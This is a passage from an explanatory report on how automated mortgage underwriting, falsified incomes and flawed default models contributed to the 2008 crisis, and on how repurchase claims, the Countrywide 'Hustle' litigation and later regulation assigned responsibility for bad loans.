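In *Liar's Loan?*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014) studied all 721,767 mortgages that one of the country's ten largest lenders made between January 2004 and February 2008. About 70 percent were low-documentation loans, which required less proof of the borrower's finances than usual, or none. The researchers had all the information the lender had collected on each borrower and could see who later fell behind on payments.

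Researchers compared low-documentation loans with fully documented ones and calculated how much of the difference in delinquency came from recorded facts, such as credit score and down payment.

| Where the bank got the loan | Extra delinquency on low-documentation loans | Part explained by recorded facts |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 4.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Long-term partner firms | 10.6 points | 0.9 points |
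| Independent brokers | 7.7 points | −0.4 points |

Low-documentation borrowers looked about as good on paper as the others, so recorded facts explained almost none of the difference between the two groups. An underwriting system that used only those facts could not have told the groups apart unless it treated missing documents as a risk in themselves.

Jiang and colleagues used fully documented loans to work out the typical income of a borrower with a given credit score, age, sex, race and neighborhood. They then used those results to estimate the true incomes of low-documentation borrowers. On average, these borrowers reported 28.7 percent more than their estimated true income. For the couple in the earlier example, that would mean claiming about $5,150 a month, close to the inflated figure used there.

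The method can't identify individual liars, because those characteristics explained only 7 percent of the variation in income. It also assumes that low-documentation borrowers did not really earn more than similar borrowers who proved their income. Jiang and colleagues left out self-employed people, for whom this assumption was weakest.

Borrowers who earn more than predicted should be less likely to default, and among fully documented loans, they were slightly less likely to do so. Among low-documentation loans from brokers, borrowers who reported more income than predicted fell behind more often. A one standard deviation increase in this unexplained income was associated with a 4-point rise in delinquency, about half the gap between brokers' low-documentation and fully documented loans. This reversal is hard to explain unless many of the reported incomes were false.

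House prices could account for some of the rest. Commenting on an earlier draft for the Center for Responsible Lending, Bocian and Ernst wanted the researchers to control for price changes in each metropolitan area. The published version uses state-level prices, which can hide large local differences. Low-documentation loans were also more popular in neighborhoods where prices had been rising fast, so their borrowers may have been more exposed when prices fell.

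Brokers' loans were 11 to 14 percentage points more likely to become delinquent than loans with the same level of documentation from the bank's own staff. About three-quarters of that gap came from weaknesses the bank could see, such as lower credit scores. The bank chose to make the loans anyway, so better data would not have stopped them. It also charged little for the added risk. Low-documentation borrowers with fixed rates paid only 0.24 percentage points more interest, about $46 a month on a typical loan, and brokers' customers paid almost nothing extra.

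### Why the default models missed the defaults

The bank in that study sold more than 85 percent of its loans. Buyers of such loans relied on statistical models to predict how many borrowers would default, and *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) offers an explanation for why those predictions were too low. The paper distinguishes hard information that an outsider can verify, such as a credit score, from soft information that is difficult to document, such as a loan officer's impression that the borrower is about to lose a job.

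Gathering soft information takes time. A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to spend that time, because the information helps it avoid some defaults. But if it sells a loan, the price depends on the credit score and other hard facts, so it has little reason to ask further questions. Once it stops asking, the borrowers it approves with the same score become riskier as a group.

Suppose loan officers used to turn away one in five applicants with a credit score of 620 after talking to them, and 6 percent of those they approved defaulted. If 30 percent of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, approving everyone would raise the default rate to nearly 11 percent, but a model based on the old loans would still predict 6 percent.

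To test this idea, Rajan and colleagues built a default model from subprime loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders sold fewer of them. The model used the credit score, loan-to-value ratio (LTV), interest rate, documentation level and type of loan. They used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. For every 1,000 loans made in 2004, it predicted about 61 defaults, but 139 borrowers defaulted. For loans made in 2006, its prediction was too low by 255 defaults per 1,000. Updating the model each year with newer loans reduced that error to 151 per 1,000.

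Falling house prices contributed, but the model had already predicted too few defaults on loans made between 2001 and 2004, when prices were rising. Even when the researchers gave an updated model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan was made, which nobody could have known in advance, about half of the error remained. The errors were largest on loans where soft information should have mattered most, including those with low credit scores and small down payments. In another test, a model based on the earliest low-documentation loans predicted defaults on those made in 1999 and 2000 with almost no error on average.

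This explanation can be consistent with Freddie Mac's finding that underwriters' opinions added nothing to LP's predictions, because those underwriters were reviewing paper files on loans that a lender had already approved. Loan officers who met subprime borrowers could have known things that never reached a file. Rajan and colleagues did not observe those conversations, so they infer the loss of soft information from the pattern of errors. False incomes could produce much the same pattern. The published version by Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) sets aside how lenders learned about borrowers and puts more weight on lenders choosing loans that looked good on the facts reported to investors, even when unreported facts were worse.

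They tested a model similar to the one S&P used to rate mortgage securities, not an underwriting system such as DU. Their results therefore concern how investors came to underestimate the risk, and only indirectly why a lender's software approved a particular borrower.

### One score from the broker to the investor

Poon argues that investors came to trade subprime loans on such a large scale because everyone involved began using the same credit score. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to treat borrowers with FICO scores above 660 as good risks. It then worked with S&P to extend LP to subprime loans, and S&P brought the scores and Freddie Mac's interpretation of them into the private market.

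S&P offered to test other companies' underwriting software. A developer sent it records of 10,000 to 15,000 loans, plus 1,000 that had gone bad, and S&P checked how well the program predicted how the loans turned out. S&P used FICO scores as a standard in these tests, which put pressure on developers to include the scores in their software. Only 30 percent of nonprime loan files contained a credit score in 1998, but virtually all did by 2003.

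According to Poon, this changed how lenders treated risky applicants. Under "control-by-screening", the enterprises' traditional approach, a lender tried to identify bad risks and refuse them. Under "control-by-risk", it could accept them and charge a higher interest rate. If 2 percent of a group of borrowers default each year and the lender loses 40 percent of the balance on each default, an extra 0.8 percentage points of interest covers the loss. If 5 percent default, the loss rises to 2 percent of the total balance, and the extra interest covers less than half of it. Pricing by risk therefore requires a good estimate of the default rate, and investors' models got that estimate wrong.

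Tanta's experience supports Poon's view that a common score was important. She says mortgage specialists valued FICO scores more for giving distant investors a rough measure of a loan's quality than for predicting defaults. Fannie Mae removed FICO scores from DU's risk assessment but still required lenders to report them. Tanta also thinks investors relied on the scores too much. Low-documentation loans often came with high scores, so investors priced them almost like prime loans.

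Bhide (2017) also connects credit scores with the growth of mortgage securities but gives government a larger role. He argues that US rules strongly encouraged lenders to rely on scores, and that this helps explain why the American market for these securities is so much larger than Europe's.

Poon deliberately avoids attributing the boom to greed or irrational optimism, because neither explains how investors could compare millions of risky loans. Her account is convincing on that point, but a common score only made the trade possible. It doesn't explain why investors wanted so many more of these loans in 2006 than in 2003, when nearly every file already had a score. Using the score also didn't require anyone to stop checking incomes.

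### Faults of the software and faults of its use

People were blaming automation before the crisis peaked. In an article by Browning quoted in Calculated Risk's *Housing* (2007), Nicolas Retsinas of Harvard said automated underwriting had "put the credit score on such a pedestal" that it obscured whether borrowers had the income. Two months later, Inside Mortgage Finance reported in *Underwriting Technology Eyed as Both Cause and Cure for Subprime Problems* (2007) that some observers considered the technology a significant cause of risky subprime lending. Bitner calls the technology's effect on the crisis "substantial".

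In 2012, Straka argued that credit scoring had kept working reasonably well because it only had to rank borrowers. Those with weak credit still defaulted more often than those with strong credit, though the scores separated them less well in the states where house prices and employment fell most. The models that investors and rating agencies used to forecast losses on subprime loans failed badly. Many relied on little more than a general credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. Most subprime borrowers had poor scores, so the score did little to distinguish among them. The models also left out warning signs such as how often a borrower had already refinanced to take out cash.

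According to Straka, those models were not part of subprime lenders' underwriting systems, which mostly followed traditional rules. Bitner says the best subprime systems went beyond basic guidelines, but a program can do that without such models by using rules for exceptions. Straka had directed consumer modeling at Freddie Mac and was writing for a credit bureau, so he had reason to defend scoring. Even if a model ranks borrowers' risk correctly, a lender that sets its cutoff or prices from past default rates can lose heavily when defaults rise.

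Rising house prices hid many bad approvals. Borrowers who could not afford their payments could sell the house or refinance, and the loan would look like a success. At the bank that Jiang and colleagues studied, low-documentation loans did not have clearly higher delinquency until 2007. Of the loans the bank made in the first half of 2004, 6.7 percent fell more than 60 days behind within 18 months. Of those it made in the second half of 2007, 23.9 percent did, although the bank had started to tighten its standards that year.

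The way lenders paid their staff could also loosen lending, even without mortgage software. *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* describes an experiment at a bank that had long paid its small-business loan officers a fixed salary. When the bank introduced incentive pay, the officers exploited it at the bank's expense. Mortgage brokers' commissions gave them a similar incentive.

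None of these studies compares similar lenders with and without automated approval, so they can't measure how much automation contributed to the problem. They give much stronger evidence of false information and missing checks than of miscalculations by the software. The evidence on contract underwriters also suggests that keeping people in the process would not have been enough, because managers and buyers wanted the loans anyway. Automation probably did the most harm by letting lenders approve such loans faster and cite a respected name to justify them.

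Some of the faults were in the software. DU and LP treated stated income as verifiable, even when the borrower had chosen a loan that ruled out verification. Tanta suggested selecting some loans at random for full proof of income, to make lying riskier, but saw no sign that any such check was working. Subprime lenders' rules also adapted badly to the boom. As the boom raised borrowers' credit scores, the riskiest grades, C and D, largely disappeared, and many more loans counted as A-minus.

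Other faults came from how managers set up the systems. According to ABA Journal's *Subprime Crisis Spotlights #1 Lender*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, Countrywide reportedly configured its computers to ignore applicants' cash reserves. Savings make a borrower less risky, so leaving them out made some applicants look riskier than they were and encouraged sales staff to offer those applicants more expensive loans.

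## Who had to answer for automated approvals that went bad?

When a loan that software had approved went bad, the company that had sold it to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac usually had to answer for it. The sales contract could force the company to buy the loan back, sometimes years after it had paid the loan officer's commission. The contract gave Fannie and Freddie no claim against the loan officer, the underwriter or the executive who had set their targets. The government won a verdict against one executive, at Countrywide, but an appeals court overturned it in 2016.

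### What the lender promised

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought too many mortgages to inspect each one before paying for it. Judge Rakoff (2015) explains in *United States of America ex rel. Edward O'Donnell v. Countrywide Financial Corporation* that they relied on representations and warranties, the lender's contractual promises about the quality of its loans.

Countrywide's contracts from the boom years show what such promises covered. *United States ex rel. O’Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc* (2016), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, quotes the main terms. Freddie Mac's selling guide required an "investment quality" mortgage, which meant a loan to someone "from whom repayment of the debt can be expected", with adequate security and made according to Freddie Mac's requirements. Fannie Mae's contract required an "Acceptable Investment", which depended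 on what the lender knew. Countrywide promised that it knew "of nothing" that could reasonably be expected to make the loan delinquent or lead private investors to reject it.

Neither promise guaranteed that the borrower would pay. If a couple with steady jobs and a sound file lost their income a year later, the lender had kept both promises and the loan's buyer bore the loss.

An approval from Desktop Underwriter (DU) or Loan Prospector (LP) relieved the lender of part of this burden. It would have been odd for Fannie Mae to blame a lender for a credit judgment that Fannie Mae's own software had made. Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* contains the current terms. If DU approves the final version of a file, the lender does not have to promise that the borrower was creditworthy or that the loan met the guide's eligibility rules. All the data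 must be "complete, accurate, and not fraudulent", and the data behind the recommendation must match the loan's final terms. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, a lender that uses DU keeps its other obligations, with specific exceptions.

A lender could not protect itself by leaving information out of DU. Fannie Mae's *Invalidation of Limited Waiver of Representations and Warranties* (2015) required it to review the whole underwriting file for information that staff had not entered or that contradicted what they had entered. The broker Rocke Andrews's advice to enter no more than LP needed was therefore safe when it meant omitting surplus income, but not when it meant omitting a debt. These rules come from later editions of the guide, so the wording in force during the boom may have differed in detail.

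### Which failures led to repurchase

Suppose DU approves our couple's loan and the lender sells it to Fannie Mae. Two years later the couple stops paying, still owing $200,000, and a reviewer at Fannie Mae opens the file.

| What the reviewer finds | Who bears the loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every figure was true, but one of the couple lost a job | Fannie Mae | The lender never promised that they would stay employed |
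| Every figure was true, but most underwriters would have refused the loan | Fannie Mae | DU's approval covers the judgment about their credit |
| Their income was $4,000 a month, not the $5,200 entered | The lender | The data were inaccurate |
| Their credit report showed a car loan that nobody entered | The lender | The data were incomplete |

Under these terms, the waiver would fail whether the couple, a broker or the lender's own employee had invented the $5,200, even if everyone else at the lender had believed the figure. DU's approval therefore relieved the lender of responsibility for weighing the risk, but the lender was still responsible for the facts, which many lenders had stopped checking during the boom.

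The usual remedy was repurchase. The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA Oversight of Enterprise Handling of Aged Repurchase Demands* (2014), an audit of the agency that regulates the two enterprises, describes how it worked. If the couple's loan was still outstanding, the lender paid off the $200,000 balance with interest and took the mortgage back. If Fannie Mae had already foreclosed and sold the house for $140,000, the lender made a "make-whole" payment to cover the $60,000 shortfall and related costs. Lenders appealed most demands, and the enterprises could also accept a milder remedy, such as correcting the defect or sharing the loss.

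### Reviews that waited for a default

Before 2013, a lender's promises about a loan lasted for the life of the loan, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mainly checked for breaches after the borrower had defaulted, according to the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA's Representation and Warranty Framework* (2014). Fannie Mae acknowledged in its *New Lender Selling Representations and Warranties Framework* (2012) that many problems had surfaced only after a loan became delinquent or the foreclosure was complete.

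A lender's chance of being caught therefore depended heavily on house prices. At the bank that Jiang and colleagues studied, borrowers were more than three times as likely to fall behind on loans from late 2007 as on loans from early 2004. Even if false incomes were equally common in both periods, a buyer that reviewed only delinquent loans would have found more than three times as many false incomes per 1,000 loans made in late 2007. While lenders were loosening their checks, rising house prices hid most of the evidence that they had broken a promise.

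After home prices fell, the repurchase demands that lenders had not resolved grew to as much as $19.6 billion at Fannie Mae and $3.9 billion at Freddie Mac between 2009 and 2012. At the end of 2012, more than 65 percent of Fannie Mae's unresolved demands and more than 40 percent of Freddie Mac's were over 120 days old.

Even before 2009, Freddie Mac had the right to charge a late fee to lenders that were slow to meet its repurchase demands, but it rarely did. The annual fee was the prime rate plus 3 percentage points, applied to the unpaid balance. With the prime rate at 3.25 percent, a lender that delayed for a year on our couple's $200,000 loan would have owed $12,500. Freddie Mac charged nobody until October 2010, when it started with Bank of America, which had bought Countrywide and had the most demands outstanding. Freddie Mac said that adding the fee to the bank's contract brought in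 $26 million more a month in repurchase payments and settled 500 more demands a month. The FHFA Office of Inspector General calculated that Freddie Mac had passed up as much as $284 million in fees between 2009 and 2012.

Fannie Mae had no late fee. Its officials told the auditors that interest charges already covered the cost of delay, and that they preferred to address a slow lender's overall performance, if necessary by suspending its right to sell loans. Suspension was a severe threat, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both needed large lenders to keep selling them mortgages. According to HousingWire's *FHFA inspector general Freddie loan review process must improve*, senior managers at Freddie Mac resisted an examiner's criticism partly because they thought pressing claims harder would damage its relations with Bank of America and other big sellers.

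### How much the lenders took back

The best measure of the total comes from Inside Mortgage Finance's *New GSE Disclosures Show Lenders Bought Back Nearly Half of Repurchase Demands*, which reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac asked lenders to repurchase about $76.4 billion of mortgages. Lenders bought back nearly half, which would be a little under $38 billion. Fannie and Freddie withdrew another 37.3 percent of their demands, or about $28.5 billion.

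These figures count loan balances, so they overstate what the lenders lost. A lender that bought back our couple's $200,000 loan and sold the house for $140,000 lost about $60,000 before costs. The withdrawals also show that a demand did not prove the lender had broken a promise. Some lenders got demands withdrawn by producing a missing document or winning the argument, but they had still spent time and money defending loans for which they owed nothing.

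The largest lenders mostly settled in bulk. In late 2010, Bank of America agreed to pay Freddie Mac $1.35 billion to end current and future claims on 787,000 loans that it and Countrywide had sold. That averages about $1,700 a loan, but most of those borrowers were presumably still paying, so the bank paid more than that per defective loan. If one loan in ten was defective, it paid about $17,000 for each. The bank also settled with Fannie Mae for $1.52 billion at around the same time. They settled again in January 2013, resolving $10.26 billion of outstanding demands.

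For most of these loans, the two companies involved settled responsibility in bulk for a negotiated sum. This spared them from arguing over individual files, and nobody had to establish who entered a false income or who should have noticed it.

### Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane

One group of loans did lead to a public trial. When the subprime market collapsed in 2007, Countrywide switched its Full Spectrum Lending division from subprime mortgages to prime loans that it could sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In August 2007 it introduced a faster process called the High Speed Swim Lane (HSSL, or the Hustle), and expanded it in October. The process ran until May 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BofA ordered to pay $1.3 billion over Countrywide lending program* (2014). The newspaper's *U.S. sues BofA, calling loan fraud ‘brazen’* (2012) quotes the government's complaint that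 loans were supposed to "move forward, never backward".

According to the complaint, Countrywide's automated underwriting system, CLUES, was central to this. National Mortgage Professional's *BofA Busted by Department of Justice for Hustling GSEs* reports the allegation that loan processors, whom Countrywide had not previously trusted even to answer borrowers' questions, entered data from the file into CLUES. If CLUES rated the risk of default as acceptable, "no underwriter would ever see the loan". The complaint alleged that this happened even with many stated-income loans, where the most important figure in the file might be unchecked. Countrywide also removed the compliance specialists from the process.

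From the start, Countrywide had let loans approved by CLUES skip the underwriter. But in 2007 it was sending loans through a former subprime division, using less experienced staff and fewer checks, while the housing market was falling.

At trial, the government argued that Countrywide had "benched" its underwriters and replaced them with inexperienced "loan specialists", who had to meet quotas and ignore quality control. The Los Angeles Times' *Bank of America’s Countrywide ordered to pay $1.3 billion* (2014) reports that Brendan Sullivan, a lawyer for Countrywide, conceded that some loans were faulty but said the company had designed the process to speed up prime lending after it gave up subprime. That purpose was sensible, since a borrower with good credit does need less scrutiny than a subprime one, but what managers did once they saw the results is a harder question.

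### Warnings about the loans

Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer, oversaw the new process. During planning, her subordinates warned that replacing trained underwriters with entry-level staff would produce many loans that the company's auditors would rate "severely unsatisfactory", a rating for loans that investors such as Fannie Mae could not accept. Rakoff writes that she brushed these concerns aside. Several sets of reviews then measured the loans' quality.

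| Review | Result |
|---|---|
| The division's own quality assurance, after the pilot | 41% "high risk" |
| The division's own quality assurance, fall 2007 | Over 80% "high risk" |
| Independent company auditors, first quarter of 2008 | About 30% "severely unsatisfactory" |
| The government's experts, for the trial | 42.8% materially defective |

A "high risk" rating meant the file had a serious problem that could make the loan ineligible for sale if nobody fixed it. Countrywide's lawyers said these ratings mostly caught procedural errors. The audits of finished loans gave that claim some support, since auditors rejected far fewer than 80 percent. But staff were correcting only 5 percent of the errors before the company paid out the loans, and Mairone knew it. The auditors' 30 percent also included some loans from outside the program, so it isn't directly comparable to the experts' 42.8 percent.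 Either figure is very high for loans the company was selling as investment quality.

None of these figures is a default rate, because a missing document could make a loan defective even if the borrower never missed a payment, and a loan with an accurate file could still end in foreclosure.

Countrywide's managers responded to the warnings by expanding the program and changing how they paid people. Steptoe's *U.S. Attorney Sues Bank of America Over Hustle*, a law firm's summary of the complaint, repeats the government's charge that Countrywide paid its employees "solely" by volume. Rakoff says more cautiously that Mairone made pay more dependent on volume. Mairone also set higher targets, approved contests for funding loans and suspended the pay penalty for poor quality. That penalty had given staff a personal reason to care whether a file was sound, and Countrywide suspended it just as its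 own reviews were finding problems in most of the files.

Mairone also restricted who could see the quality reports. When Edward O'Donnell, an employee who had raised concerns, was preparing a presentation on loan quality for Countrywide's executives, she told him to remove the results. Two other executives sat on the program's steering committee and received the same reports. Cliff Kitashima, the division's chief credit officer, knew that quality was "in the ditch". Greg Lumsden, the division's president, pressed O'Donnell to devote more resources to getting the auditors' worst ratings overturned.

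### The verdict and the penalties

O'Donnell sued in February 2012 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person bring a case on the government's behalf. The government took up the case and added claims under the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989. That law provides civil penalties for mail or wire fraud that affects a federally insured bank. Only the claims the government added reached the jury.

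After a month-long trial, the jury found Countrywide, its successor Bank of America, and Mairone liable in October 2013. The case was civil, so nobody was convicted of a crime. In July 2014 Rakoff ordered the companies to pay $1,267,491,770 and Mairone to pay $1 million. According to *Statement of Manhattan U.S. Attorney Preet Bharara*, the companies' penalty was based on what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had paid for the misrepresented loans. Rakoff used the experts' defect rate of 42.8 percent, which implies that the two enterprises had paid about $3 billion for all the HSSL loans.

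Mairone's lawyer called her a scapegoat. The claim has some merit, because the government accused three executives of intending to deceive the buyers but sued only her. Kitashima and Lumsden had seen the same reports and supported many of the same decisions. But the evidence in Rakoff's ruling suggests that she had done more than anyone else to push the program forward. She argued that she could not learn anything about a loan's "investment quality" from warnings about its "quality", because she treated the two as separate concepts. Rakoff replied that this defied common sense.

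The case concerned the people who decided what would happen before and after the CLUES software ran. Neither court's ruling depended on CLUES, and no one had to decide whether the program had miscalculated a risk or whether it was reasonable to rely on its rating.

### What the appeals court decided

In May 2016 the Second Circuit reversed the verdict and ordered judgment for all the defendants. It held that breaking a promise in a contract, even deliberately, is not fraud by itself. To prove fraud based on the promise, the government had to show that Countrywide already intended to break it when it made the contract.

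The judges explained this with the example of a company that agrees to deliver widgets of a certain standard for five years. The company intends to keep its promise, and its first deliveries meet the standard. Then production goes wrong, and it knowingly ships bad widgets without telling the buyer. The buyer can sue for breach of contract, but the company did not lie when it made the promise and has made no new statement since.

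The judges thought Countrywide was in the same position. It had signed its contracts with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before the HSSL program began, and the government did not claim that it had meant to cheat them when it signed. None of the three executives had negotiated the contracts or spoken to either enterprise about the loans.

The government argued that Countrywide had repeated its promise with every sale, since each loan had to be of investment quality "as of" the date it was transferred. The judges concluded that Countrywide made the promise when it signed the contract, because the contract used the present tense, "warrants and represents". They read the transfer date as setting only when the loan had to meet the standard. The government would have had a much stronger case if the contract had required a new signed statement about quality with each delivery.

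To decide whether any reasonable jury could have found fraud, the judges accepted the government's evidence and disregarded most of the evidence against it. Taken that way, the evidence showed that Countrywide had knowingly sold loans that broke its promises, but the judges held that this was not enough to prove fraud. They did not find that the loans were good or that the executives were unaware of the problems. They also left open whether keeping silent could be fraud for someone with a duty to speak, since the jury had not considered that theory, and they did not rule on the defendants' complaint that Rakoff had excluded some of their witnesses.

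The two courts also disagreed about the importance of repurchase. Rakoff thought that promising a refund does not make it harmless to misdescribe what you are selling. The appeals judges saw repurchase as part of the bargain, in which Countrywide had agreed either to deliver good loans or to buy back bad ones. In *Breach of Contract ≠ Fraud*, law professor Miller defends the appeals ruling, arguing that treating breaches of contract as fraud would impose liability on innocent parties and discourage efficient behavior.

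That reasoning is sound for ordinary trade between companies, where a seller may have good reasons to break a contract and pay damages. It works less well when the seller controls nearly all the information. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reviewed few loans before a default, so they could demand repurchase only for defects they later discovered. Countrywide's executives had limited who could see the reports that would have revealed those defects. After the ruling, Countrywide still owed whatever its contracts required, but Mairone had signed no contract with Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, so she owed them nothing once the fraud claim failed.

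The companies had probably already paid some compensation for these loans. Bank of America's settlements with the two enterprises covered hundreds of thousands of Countrywide mortgages, and the largest settlement came before the trial. The reversal therefore cancelled a $1.27 billion penalty but did not necessarily leave the enterprises uncompensated.

### Certifying loans for federal insurance

Lenders made a more direct statement when they used federal mortgage insurance. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) let approved lenders decide which loans it would insure, and it paid the claim if the borrower defaulted. In return, according to a court filing published by the U.S. Department of Justice, lenders had to submit truthful certifications, use qualified underwriters, make sure the information was accurate, run a quality control program, and report serious defects.

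The result from the FHA's scorecard determined what a lender had to certify. If the scorecard referred the loan to a person, an underwriter certified having personally reviewed the application and used due diligence. If it accepted the loan, a representative of the lender certified the integrity of the data and the loan's eligibility for insurance. No underwriter had to certify a judgment about the borrower's credit on an accepted loan. The paperwork therefore gave some support to staff who thought of an accepted loan as the system's decision, although the lender still had to vouch for every figure it had entered.

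Each certification was a new statement by the lender about a particular loan, which the government had lacked in its case against Countrywide. The Second Circuit mentioned false certifications as an example of conduct that can be fraud even between parties to a contract. Under the False Claims Act, the government can also recover three times its loss. If the FHA lost $60,000 on our couple's mortgage because the lender had knowingly certified a false income, the lender could owe $180,000 plus penalties. Under an ordinary repurchase, it would have owed about $60,000.

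In April 2016, about six weeks before the Countrywide reversal, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle claims over its FHA loans and accepted responsibility for having certified some loans that did not qualify for the insurance. The settlement also covered one of the bank's vice presidents, whom the government had sued. He had worked in quality control, checking loans after the bank made them. Such cases rarely name an employee, and even this one did not name the staff who had taken or approved the applications.

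### Who paid

Lenders took back tens of billions of dollars' worth of mortgages, and many more lenders had to defend their files. Most of this happened after the boom and involved loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Richard Bitner, a former subprime lender, was therefore too sweeping when he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that no party had to take responsibility for loans that went bad. But he was describing subprime lending, in which lenders sold mainly to private investors. Those contracts contained similar repurchase promises, which buyers rarely enforced while house prices were rising. By the time they tried, many of the lenders had gone out of business and had no money to buy back loans. More than 100 nonbank lenders collapsed after losing their funding in 2007.

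Bitner's remark is therefore a fair description of how lending felt at the time, but not of what the contracts said. Lenders were liable all along, even though a lender in 2005 could see an approval, a willing buyer and very few repurchase demands.

The companies that paid were often not the ones that had made the decisions. Bank of America bought Countrywide in 2008, after the HSSL program had ended, and Bank of America's shareholders bore the cost of the repurchases. When lenders could not pay, or Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not pursue them, Fannie and Freddie kept the losses. Taxpayers had to support both companies after the government took control of them in September 2008.

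Executives fared much better. The appeals court cancelled Mairone's $1 million penalty, and Kitashima and Lumsden were never defendants, so none of the three had to pay a penalty for the HSSL loans. They may have suffered in other ways, since being accused of fraud for four years is hard even on someone who wins.

Countrywide's managers had removed underwriters from many of the decisions, so there was often no underwriter to blame. At lenders that kept them, underwriters checked the data on which the company's liability depended, yet Huntington did not record which underwriter had approved a loan that later defaulted. Repurchase gave companies a strong reason to trace a false figure back to the person who let it through, but the contracts did not require them to do so.

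Loan officers and loan processors had the least to lose from a bad approval. Their employer paid them when a loan closed, and the buyer's claim went to the employer. A lender could pass some of the responsibility on to its staff, as Countrywide had once done by deducting pay for poor quality. Independent brokers could be more exposed. Andrews's firm had agreed to buy back bad loans that it validated itself, although a small brokerage could not have afforded to buy back many.

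Repurchases also affected borrowers who had nothing to do with the original loans. In *Reps and Warrants*, Goodman and Zhu (2014) argue that the threat of repurchase was a hidden reason mortgages backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had become harder to get than in 2001. A lender that had just paid for defects in old files might refuse a borrower whom DU would accept, because it feared that a reviewer would find a mistake years later. Repurchases have since become rare. The actuarial firm Milliman (2026) estimates that lenders will eventually buy back 0.168 percent of the loans in its latest figures for Fannie Mae, or about one in 600.

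## How were the rules on responsibility rewritten after 2008?

After 2008, Congress made loan officers personally answerable for how they treat borrowers, and made lenders answerable to borrowers for checking their ability to repay. It did not make any employee answerable for an honest credit decision that turned out badly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac put a time limit on many of their repurchase claims against lenders, and later gave up claims over some facts that their software had validated.

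### What a loan officer can lose

The SAFE Act of July 2008 covers people who take mortgage applications and negotiate loan terms for pay. They must all join a national registry and submit fingerprints for a background check. Loan officers at brokerages and nonbank lenders also need a state license. To get one, they must take at least 20 hours of classes, pass a test and have no felony conviction in the past seven years, or at any time if the crime involved fraud or dishonesty.

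States must also refuse a license to anyone whose license another state has revoked. A broker who invents a borrower's income can therefore lose the right to work for any brokerage or nonbank lender in the country. A lender's own underwriters generally need no license. Since 2014, lenders have had to put the loan officer's name and registry number on the application, the loan note and the mortgage, but not the underwriter's, so anyone investigating a bad loan can more easily find out who sold it than who approved it.

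Since 2011, federal rules have limited how lenders pay loan officers. Before then, a broker could earn more by persuading a borrower to accept a higher interest rate. Now pay can't depend on the loan's terms, although it can be a fixed percentage of the amount lent. A loan officer paid 1 percent earns $2,000 on our couple's $200,000 loan whether the rate is 6 percent or 7.

This removes a reason to overcharge borrowers, but it does little to make a loan officer care about default. The loan officer still earns a commission only if the loan closes, and a lender can still reward volume, as Countrywide did. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on the rules also allows, but does not require, lenders to base pay on the accuracy of a loan officer's files or the long-term performance of the loans.

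A borrower can sue a loan officer who breaks the pay rules or steers them into a worse loan to earn more. The most the loan officer can owe is the borrower's actual loss or three times the pay from the loan, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. For our couple's loan, three times the pay is $6,000. These rules don't make the loan officer responsible for the quality of the credit decision, so one who treated the couple honestly owes nothing under them if the couple later stops paying.

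### When an approval was a legal defense

Since January 2014, the ability-to-repay rule has required lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith determination that a borrower can repay the loan, and to verify the income or assets they rely on. This ended stated-income loans for ordinary home buyers.

A borrower who shows that the lender broke the rule can recover up to three years of interest and fees, among other damages. On a $200,000 loan at 6.5 percent, three years of interest comes to about $38,000. The borrower can also raise the claim as a defense against foreclosure, even if an investor now owns the loan.

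Lenders could protect themselves by making a "qualified mortgage", which the law presumes to be affordable. Borrowers could not challenge that presumption unless the loan was unusually expensive. The standard version could not have risky features, such as interest-only payments, or a debt-to-income ratio (DTI) above 43 percent.

Under a temporary provision, a loan that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac was eligible to buy could also count as a qualified mortgage, with no separate limit on the DTI. The lender could prove eligibility with an approval from Desktop Underwriter (DU) or Loan Prospector (LP). Suppose our couple earned $4,000 a month and would pay $1,840 toward housing and other debts, a DTI of 46 percent. That was too high for a standard qualified mortgage, but an approval from DU, based on accurate data, would still protect the lender. The lender would not get this protection just because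 its own underwriter judged the couple a good risk.

The approval did not protect a lender that had entered the wrong facts. The Bureau's commentary gave the example of a loan that DU approved based on an income of $50,000, which the lender's documents did not support. If DU would have rejected the loan at the true income, the loan had never been a qualified mortgage. The lender was still responsible for the data, as it was under the sales contracts.

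The Bureau replaced both the 43 percent limit and the temporary provision with a test based on price. Lenders could use the new test from March 2021, and the temporary provision expired in October 2022. The test compares a loan's annual percentage rate, which includes some fees, with a benchmark for similar loans. If the benchmark is 6.5 percent, most loans below 8 percent give the lender full protection. Between 8 and 8.75 percent, the borrower can still try to show that the loan was unaffordable. A loan at 8.75 percent or above is not a qualified mortgage of this kind.

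An approval alone no longer proves that a loan qualifies. The lender must consider and verify the borrower's debts and income, although it can meet the verification standard by following specified parts of the enterprises' guides. This requirement probably matters more than the price test. The bank that Jiang and colleagues studied charged so little extra for fixed-rate low-documentation loans that most of them would have passed a price test.

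These rules may change again. *CFPB to explore mortgage rule changes as RFI heads to OMB* (Nunes, 2026) reported in June that the Bureau was considering changes to the rules on loan officer pay and ability to repay. In July the Bureau requested comment on mortgage disclosures, the right to cancel a refinance and reverse mortgages (Wolak, 2026, *CFPB seeks input on mortgage disclosures and TRID rules*). The request does not itself change any rule. *Debate around CFPB's proposed mortgage disclosure rule changes rumbles on* (Cueto, 2026) links the review to an executive order by President Trump.

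### A time limit on repurchase

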